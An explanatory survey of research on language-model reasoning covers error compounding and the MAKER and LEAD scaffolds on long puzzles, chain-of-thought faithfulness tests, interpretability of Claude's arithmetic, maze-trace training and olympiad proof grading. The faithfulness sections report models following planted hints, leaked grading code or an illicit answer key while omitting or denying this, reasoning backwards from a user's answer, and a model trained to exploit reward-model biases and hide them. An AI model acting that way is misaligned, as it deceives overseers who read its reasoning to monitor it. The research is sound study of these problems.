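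Models showed a different weakness in River Crossing, where they misapplied a simple rule in puzzles short enough to fit on a page. That finding holds even without the impossible cases, but it describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of its time. The 2026 results show that not all language models have this weakness.

The fall in thinking tokens is also real, but it shows what models attempt, which training can change. A model could be trained to persist, to use a program or to report that it hasn't done the work, all without a new kind of network.

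Shojaee and colleagues describe their puzzles as a "narrow slice" of reasoning. They tested a few models from one period, and length, effort and difficulty all changed together as the puzzles grew, so the experiment can't identify a fundamental barrier. In 2026 tests, models broke down at different levels on different puzzles, and the model that solved the hardest Rubik's Cubes was not the one that solved the hardest logic formulas. A single limit shared by all the models would not produce that pattern.

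## A million-move puzzle solved without error

In November 2025, five months after Apple's paper, researchers used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and every one was correct. They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning model, whereas the reasoning models in Apple's tests had failed at eight or nine disks. The scaffold made the difference by splitting the work into single moves and taking votes on each one.

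### How small errors add up

As in the earlier puzzles, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *s* steps with probability *p*ˢ if its errors are independent, equally likely at every step and irreversible. With 99.9% accuracy per move, it would finish a ten-disk tower (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time.

The same formula implies that small improvements can matter a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps that a model can complete half the time:

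*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last improvement is less than a tenth of a percentage point on a test of single steps and could look like stagnation, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues measured execution separately from planning and knowledge by giving models a task that requires neither. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "house" is 14 and "river" is −6, a model that receives "house" and then "river" should answer 14 and then 8.

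The team tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer immediately. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

The decline could come from the prompt getting longer with every turn or from the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues changed the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone was not a problem for them,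 but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. One possible reason is that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many mistakes that may be another mistake.

With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models lost no accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, but the software also removed their earlier chains of thought from the prompt, which may have helped. Showing an ordinary model only the most recent turns also reduced the effect of earlier errors.

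The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. In September 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without a chain of thought, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning, including in Apple's tests. Their conclusion is persuasive for the Tower of Hanoi, where models had the method and still made mistakes, but it doesn't explain the failures in River Crossing, which is short and requires search.

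### Does every step carry the same risk?

Whether errors are equally likely at every step also matters for longer, more realistic tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent might have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Doubling the length of the task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

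Ord has since concluded from newer analyses that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half have a 10% risk. The average risk on the first step is 5.5%. By step 50, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average risk is close to 1%, even though the risk within each task stayed constant.

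Zhao also tested directly whether the length of a task affects accuracy on its individual steps. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer input lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A model may therefore do better on a long task if each step gets its own short prompt.

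### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, the scaffold that solved the 20-disk puzzle. For every move, the software starts a new call to the model with the rules, the solution method, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. Because no call contains the full history, the model never sees a long record of its own mistakes. The interactive test described earlier kept the full history in the prompt, and the models often went in circles.

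Splitting up the task doesn't remove the compounding, since a million calls offer a million chances to fail. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move and accepts the first one that has *k* more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case, the vote chooses correctly with probability

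1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Required lead *k* | Chance that a vote goes wrong | Chance of solving all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three to four takes only about one more call per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the task's length. Voting on long sequences is much less efficient, because two long answers seldom match exactly. By the team's formula, asking this model for 500 moves per call would cost more than 100 times as much for the same reliability.

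The third part of MAKER discards badly formatted or overly long answers before they count as votes, because both are signs of error. A position is badly formatted if, for example, it does not list each of the 20 disks exactly once. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misjudged which disks it could move, found three legal moves where the method allows only one, and kept disputing its own conclusions until it reached the token limit.

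### The run and its cost

Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves before paying to run the whole puzzle. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, and using it saved the team thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

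The researchers required a lead of three votes and discarded answers longer than 750 tokens. Each move needed at least three votes, so the puzzle took over three million calls. The shortest answers in the first round had 256 tokens, so the run must have produced at least about 800 million tokens.

A short program could list the same moves in about a second. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether a system of language models can carry out a very long task. The run shows that it can, but it is not evidence that gpt-4.1-mini could have worked out how to solve the puzzle, because the prompt contained the method. When the team left the method out, the models usually suggested the same one, so the more important human contribution was probably deciding what counts as a step and what information each call needs.

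### When the votes agree on a mistake

Voting corrects errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not errors that a model makes consistently. Majority voting helped Gemma3 12B only a little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running totals.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the errors were mostly independent. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. The full puzzle had exceptions, such as move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in many answers the model read one list from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. These answers had the same wrong move but two different resulting positions, so their votes were split between two candidates, which made it easier for the correct answer to win.

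Single moves can be harder for models in other puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, and gave them a rule for choosing each move. As in MAKER, the model chose one move per call and was shown only the current position. Most moves were almost always right, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 of each colour.

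Extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on such a move. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the formula gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes and under 2% when it is ten. Later calls include no record of how the position arose, so nothing corrects the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

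When the models made a mistake, they had usually chosen a legal move but miscopied the board. For example, o4-mini tended to leave out one checker when it wrote a long row of identical red ones. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors, though they did not test this. If so, these steps are hard more because of the notation than the puzzle. Different models also tended to fail at different steps, so a vote among several models might help.

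### Looking a few moves ahead

LEAD, short for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, gives the model some context back, but only when it seems to need it:

1. The software samples several answers for the next move. If they all agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
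3. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and samples again.
4. It counts what the remaining sequences propose for the current move and repeats the process until one proposal leads by three votes.

Starting earlier helps because some steps are hard only when the model starts with them. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Earlier correct moves seem to make further correct moves more likely, just as earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely in self-conditioning.

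The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Apple's reasoning models had failed with four checkers of each colour, but they were older and had to search for a solution.

With 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, almost five times as many as voting. It also does nothing when all the first samples give the same wrong move. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers of each colour, this happened so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first samples from 17 to 70. The model then solved 80% of the puzzles.

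### Tasks without clean steps

Both puzzles have steps of equal size, a complete description of the current position, and only one or a few right answers at each step. Most tasks are less neatly defined. In *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, Kar and Kumar (2025) object that MAKER assumes the boundaries between steps are known in advance, which they consider unrealistic outside puzzles. Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, describes the result in its announcement *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning for future work.

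A small experiment by Meyerson and colleagues partly answers this objection. They let gpt-4.1-mini decide how to split up long multiplication. In some calls, the model proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and in others it voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. Models can therefore find a workable way to split up problems in at least one domain, although long multiplication has a standard method that appears in many textbooks.

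How finely a task should be split depends on how predictable it is. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that an elaborate division can give a step instructions that turn out not to fit when the step is reached. Everything in the Tower of Hanoi is predictable, so extreme division works unusually well there.

Failures also look different in less tidy tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together, mostly on research questions. Claude read each run and recorded where it went wrong. The original fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through, often as a bad decision or an invented fact. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error turned up before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning the agents to their state just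 before the fault would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice their mistakes and recover.

### Improving the scaffold or the model

MAKER shows that reliability can come from the scaffold as well as from the model. At an error rate of one in 1,000, gpt-4.1-mini would have an even chance of making about 700 moves without a mistake. With the scaffold, it made more than a million without error and with no further training. Apple's results were therefore a poor guide to what a system built from language models could do, even with the models available at the time.

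But the scaffold depends on the model being right more often than wrong at every step, and LEAD's results show how a few exceptions can ruin a long task. A better model needs fewer votes, and it can also be reliable on steps where no amount of voting could fix a weaker model's errors. For tasks like those Wang and colleagues examined, repeated sampling would probably help less than one of the controls they recommend, a separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored. In tasks like block stacking, a program can check each step and provide a guarantee that neither voting nor a judge can.

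## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

When no program can check a model's steps, people often read its chain of thought to judge the answer and to find out how the model reached it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where mistakes are dangerous.

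This use of the text assumes that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with helpfulness and validity. A chain of thought is helpful if the model answers correctly more often when it writes one, and valid if every step is correct and follows from the ones before. Suppose a model answers the pencil problem by writing "3 times 4 is 12, and 12 minus 5 is 7". These steps are valid, but they would be unfaithful if the model had remembered the 7 and then added steps that lead to it. A chain of thought can also help without being valid, as when GPT-4's working helped it decode ciphers even though the working was partly wrong.

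*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also influence the answer directly. Both routes can operate at once, so faithfulness is a matter of degree.

### Planted hints

Nobody can list everything that influenced a model's answer, so researchers add an influence of their own and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, before there were reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin's team biased models with a pattern in the positions of the answers, or with a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers changed, but their explanations didn't mention the reason. The online essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the chains of thought stay roughly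 the same while the answers change, something other than the chain must be affecting the answers.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different option. They counted a switch to the hinted option as influence and had another language model check whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they saw none in the question.

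Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints were slightly more explicit, and all of them pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The table leaves out a sixth type of hint, which rarely worked.

| What the prompt claims about the hinted answer | Share of influenced answers whose chain acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
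| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| It is the answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints more often when the hints suggested cheating than when they applied social pressure. Acknowledgment rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

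These percentages depend heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. For Qwen3.5-27B, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 68.3% of the chains faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models put the figure at 98.9%. The wording of the hints also differed between the studies. Comparing two hints or two models under the same judge is therefore more informative than any single rate.

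### Hint tests on models from 2026

Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini, and found that all of them still followed some hints to wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user, but it often followed what looked like leaked grading code. These results contradict Anthropic's documentation for some of its recent models, which had suggested that hint tests no longer worked because the models had mostly stopped using the hints.

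All 30 models acknowledged hints more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a model that failed a question once may solve it on a second attempt without using the correct hint, and so has no use of it to acknowledge. When Redwood removed the questions that a model sometimes solved without help, the difference shrank to 19 points. This is mildly good news for someone who reads chains of thought to catch bad influences, because influences that lead to errors are more likely to appear in the text.

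The GPT-5.6 models were an exception, following wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioning them. But OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, so the summary may have left out mentions of the hint that were in the original text. Redwood also tested DeepSeek-R1 and reproduced Anthropic's low figure only when it used Claude 3 Opus, a model from the same period as the original study, as the judge. An automated system did much of the work under human direction, and the post's author estimates a roughly 85% chance that all its basic conclusions are right.

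Hints in a test question are artificial. An AI agent often learns about its user from emails or files it retrieves with a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's leanings. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leanings, and it came in either the user's message or a tool result. The researchers checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

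Every model stated such a decision less often when the information came through a tool, even though the text was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also did so less often when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

Some of these omissions may not be real. Each question had two sides, and the answers matched the user's preference only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition, so many matches could be luck. A model that matched the preference by luck would have made no decision to follow it, and so would have none to report. If information from tools had less influence on the answers, a larger share of the matches there would be luck, which would widen the gap.

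### Clues that a model can't use without writing

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argue that hint tests fail to distinguish unfaithful text from incomplete text. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any written account of it must leave things out. For some models, more than half of the chains that the hint test classed as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. Hints also appeared in the chains much more often when the researchers allowed the models more computation. But a reader who sees only one chain still needs that chain to mention the relevant influence on the answer.

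A model can process a clue like "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, without having to write anything about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, therefore used 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange containing a brainteaser about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The emails add that the target answer is 4 more than the brainteaser's solution, so the model has to work out 3 + 8 = 11 and then 11 + 4 = 15.

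METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR also measured how well each model could decipher each clue without a chain of thought.

METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentioned using a clue or showed every major step of the reasoning. A chain that correctly works through the clue's calculation therefore counts as faithful even if it falsely attributes "multiply 8 and 2" to a dream. METR found only three plausibly unfaithful chains among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without writing out the reasoning. However, the models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was hard.

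METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, and asked whether the model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% when the clue was easy enough to use without written reasoning. Even when the chain of thought omits the clue, it seldom contains a convincing solution to a hard problem that the model couldn't solve without the clue.

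The false alarms would matter more outside the experiment. If only one run in 1,000 involved the behaviour of interest, a detector with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have encouraged the models to write about the clues.

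METR's result agrees with the theorems about work that a model has to write out. It doesn't extend to influences that require no intermediate reasoning, such as a user's politics. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers tailored to the user. Seeing the chain of thought detectably helped it only when the preference had appeared in the user's own message.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

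Hint tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. In a few cases, researchers have also compared a model's account of its method with its internal computation. The clearest case is an addition problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which the Anthropic team used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" in a single forward pass.

The graph shows two paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. It has memorized the last digits of one-digit sums, as people do, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1 from the units to the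 tens.

When the team asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues recomputed the graph for this longer conversation and found the same two paths leading to 95. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote but learned to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate.

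Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example is more about whether a model knows how it works than whether a chain of thought is faithful. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, later passes could have used that text, and the explanation might have been true.

The same team also studied a chain of thought in which the order was right. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this number came from dividing the user's 4 by 5, so Claude had worked backwards from the suggestion and presented the result as a calculation. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8, and when they changed the user's suggestion, its working changed to match.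 On an easier problem, which required the square root of 64, Claude calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested.

One feature in the addition graph is also evidence that the model learned a general skill rather than just storing the answer to 36 + 59. The feature, which is for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, also became active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

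Much of the process remains unexplained. The graph doesn't show how Claude recognizes that a citation calls for addition. In the cosine problem, it doesn't show why Claude used the suggestion at all, because the method takes the network's attention patterns as given. Without a suggestion, Claude sometimes stated a cosine and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, though their method may have missed one. A reasoning model's chain of thought can be thousands of words long, but according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

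### Training on the wrong working

To test whether the content of written steps is responsible for any improvement they bring, Kambhampati's group trained models on working that belonged to other problems. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The model first writes a record, or trace, of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and then writes a path from start to goal.

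A\* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it explores the cell *n* with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. With the start in column 1 and row 3 and the goal in column 2 and row 5, *h* at the start is 1 + 2 = 3. The trace lists every cell that the algorithm adds or explores, along with these two numbers, so a program can replay it and find the first illegal step. No such check is possible for the loosely worded chains of thought that commercial models write.

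The team trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct traces, and others from shuffled traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of an unrelated maze. The table shows how often the models found a legal path.

| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Tree-like mazes | Mazes with random walls | Caves |
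|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Tree-like | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tree-like | Shuffled | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they found paths at least as often as models trained on correct traces and far more often than the model trained without traces. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the path, the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls solved 89.1% of mazes of that type, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

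The study doesn't establish why irrelevant traces help. When the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of shuffled traces approached 100%. The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), suggests that traces may help by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit. The extra tokens may also give the network more positions for parallel computation, as lists of numbers seem to do in two-hop questions. Whatever the reason, a trace of another maze has no information about the current one, so the network must have computed the path inside its forward passes or while writing it out.

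Valmeekam and colleagues also question treating a long chain of thought as a sign of hard thinking, as Apple's researchers did when they measured effort in tokens. Across all the test mazes, the length of the model's trace had almost no linear correlation with the number of steps A\* needed. For the model trained on tree-like mazes, trace length was misleading on unfamiliar types of maze but ranked tree-like ones by difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

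The maze experiment shows that a gain from intermediate text is not evidence that the text is meaningful. The text of existing reasoning models may still be meaningful, because nobody trained those models on shuffled working. On ciphers, GPT-4 lost the benefit of written steps when asterisks replaced the letters. A model can evidently learn to benefit from meaningful or meaningless text, depending on its training and the task. The group that ran the maze experiment reports largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on the same mazes, which answers the objection about model size but not the one about training.

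### The "mirage" study

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a chain of thought works when the problem resembles the training data and fails otherwise, because the model reproduces familiar patterns of reasoning instead of applying logic. Since only the companies that build large models know what data they used, the team trained its own models from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

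The models learned to transform short strings of letters with two operations. One replaces the letters using the cipher with a shift of 13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. The team then varied the problems in several ways:

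- Task: models that had seen every pair of operations except two moves in a row got 0.01% of those problems completely right, compared with 100% on familiar pairs.
- Length: models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.
- Format: inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question lowered accuracy, and insertions did the most damage.

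Some errors affected only the written step or only the answer. In the test of two moves in a row, the models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but almost always got the answer wrong. In another test, the models had learned to replace letters first and then move them, but the question asked for the opposite order. They followed the order they had learned, so the written step was wrong, but the answer was right because both orders produce the same string (CCYRN for APPLE).

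Zhao and colleagues support their hypothesis with a theorem. If no single answer can incur a loss (a penalty for errors) greater than *B*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

*R*(test) ≤ *R*(training) + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

Here *R* is the average loss, *n* is the number of training examples and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test problems. The theorem guarantees good performance when the two are similar. It doesn't predict failure when they differ, because it only limits how large the loss can be. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least *B*, which the loss can't exceed anyway. For operations that never occur in training, Δ is 1. The evidence for brittleness therefore comes entirely from the experiments.

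One objection is that a model trained only on four-letter strings is a poor stand-in for one trained on much of the internet, because nothing in its training indicates that other lengths exist. Some of the tests are also impossible for any learner. In one, the models were trained only on letter replacements and tested only on moves, so they had never seen what a move does. The test with the missing pair of operations is fairer, and the models did fail it, but they recovered quickly when the team added unfamiliar problems, about one in every 6,700 training examples. A large model's training data is so varied that it may often contain the few examples needed.

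Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting lacks the richness of natural language. To show that the results carry over, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same letter problems and found similar declines. But both models had given random answers before the fine-tuning, so what they knew about these problems came from the same narrow data. This result, like Apple's fine-tuning on school mathematics, shows that a large model can learn a narrow skill without generalizing far beyond its training examples. It is weak evidence about skills that a model acquired from broad training.

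The hypothesis is also hard to test on commercial models. If nobody can measure how far a problem is from the training data, a defender can explain any success by saying the problem must have been close. Quanta Magazine notes that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The solution can't have been in the training data, although each of its steps may have resembled something that was. If pattern matching includes combining familiar steps in new ways, the hypothesis no longer distinguishes it from reasoning, since people also build proofs from familiar steps.

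### Looking inside or reading the text

A right answer doesn't show which method a model used, as the stored table of pencil answers illustrated. Plausible written steps don't show it either, because models can write steps that played no part in the answer. Methods that give the same answer to one problem can give different answers to others, so anyone who needs to predict how a model will behave in new situations has a reason to use interpretability to examine its computation directly.

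The argument is most persuasive when a model has been given a reason to leave something out. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers. For example, the program gave higher scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalized the model for mentioning these biases. A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic. When Lindsey's team suppressed the related features, the probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. However, the team already knew about the hidden goal, and they warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

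Written reasoning may be an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer, but that doesn't mean today's tools for inspecting the model's internals are a better one. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad the model uses, rather than as a report that may be true or false. A scratchpad can be informative even if it is incomplete, and a detector can read thousands of them in the time a person needs to understand one graph of the model's internals. For long tasks, reading the text is therefore more useful at present.

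Reading a model's written reasoning works least well for computation short enough to need no text. Attribution graphs work best there, because the prompts are short. A developer could use an automatic reader for long chains of reasoning and internal checks for quick judgments, such as whether the model is deferring to its user. Reading also depends on training that leaves the text informative. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, and Young reports that the models then mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

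## Competition mathematics and what reinforcement learning adds

Every step of a mathematical proof has to be valid, however its author found it. Grading proofs therefore tests a model's reasoning even if nobody knows whether the text matches the computation inside the network. In early 2025 most mathematics tests for language models instead checked only the final answer against an answer key, as the altered school problems did. On some of these tests, such as the American competition AIME, the best models did about as well as top human contestants.

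In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants qualify for the olympiad through the AIME and must write full proofs. Testing began within hours of the problems' release in March, so the first models tested can't have seen the solutions.

Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had all been on their country's olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two of them independently marked every solution out of 7, with partial credit, so a perfect total was 42. None of the six models in the first round averaged more than 2 points. The team later added five more, including the top four in this table:

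| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Total out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Problems 1 and 4 were the easiest, and the models scored almost nothing on the other four. All of the top four models except Gemini came out after the problems became public, so their training data may have included solutions from online forums.

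### The right answer without a proof

Problem 5 shows why grading proofs gave such a different picture. It asks for which positive integers *k* the expression

(1/(*n* + 1)) × Σ C(*n*, *i*)ᵏ, summed over *i* from 0 to *n*

is a whole number for every positive integer *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For *n* = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Anyone who tries these cases will guess that the answer is all even numbers, and the guess is correct. The case *n* = 2 even proves that odd numbers fail. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that every even *k* works for every *n*. A test of final answers would give full marks for the guess, but no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 for its proof.

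The graders recorded the first error in each failed solution and sorted the errors into four types:

- Faulty logic was the most common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, proved a claim for one case and then treated it as proved for all of them. o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and skipped it.
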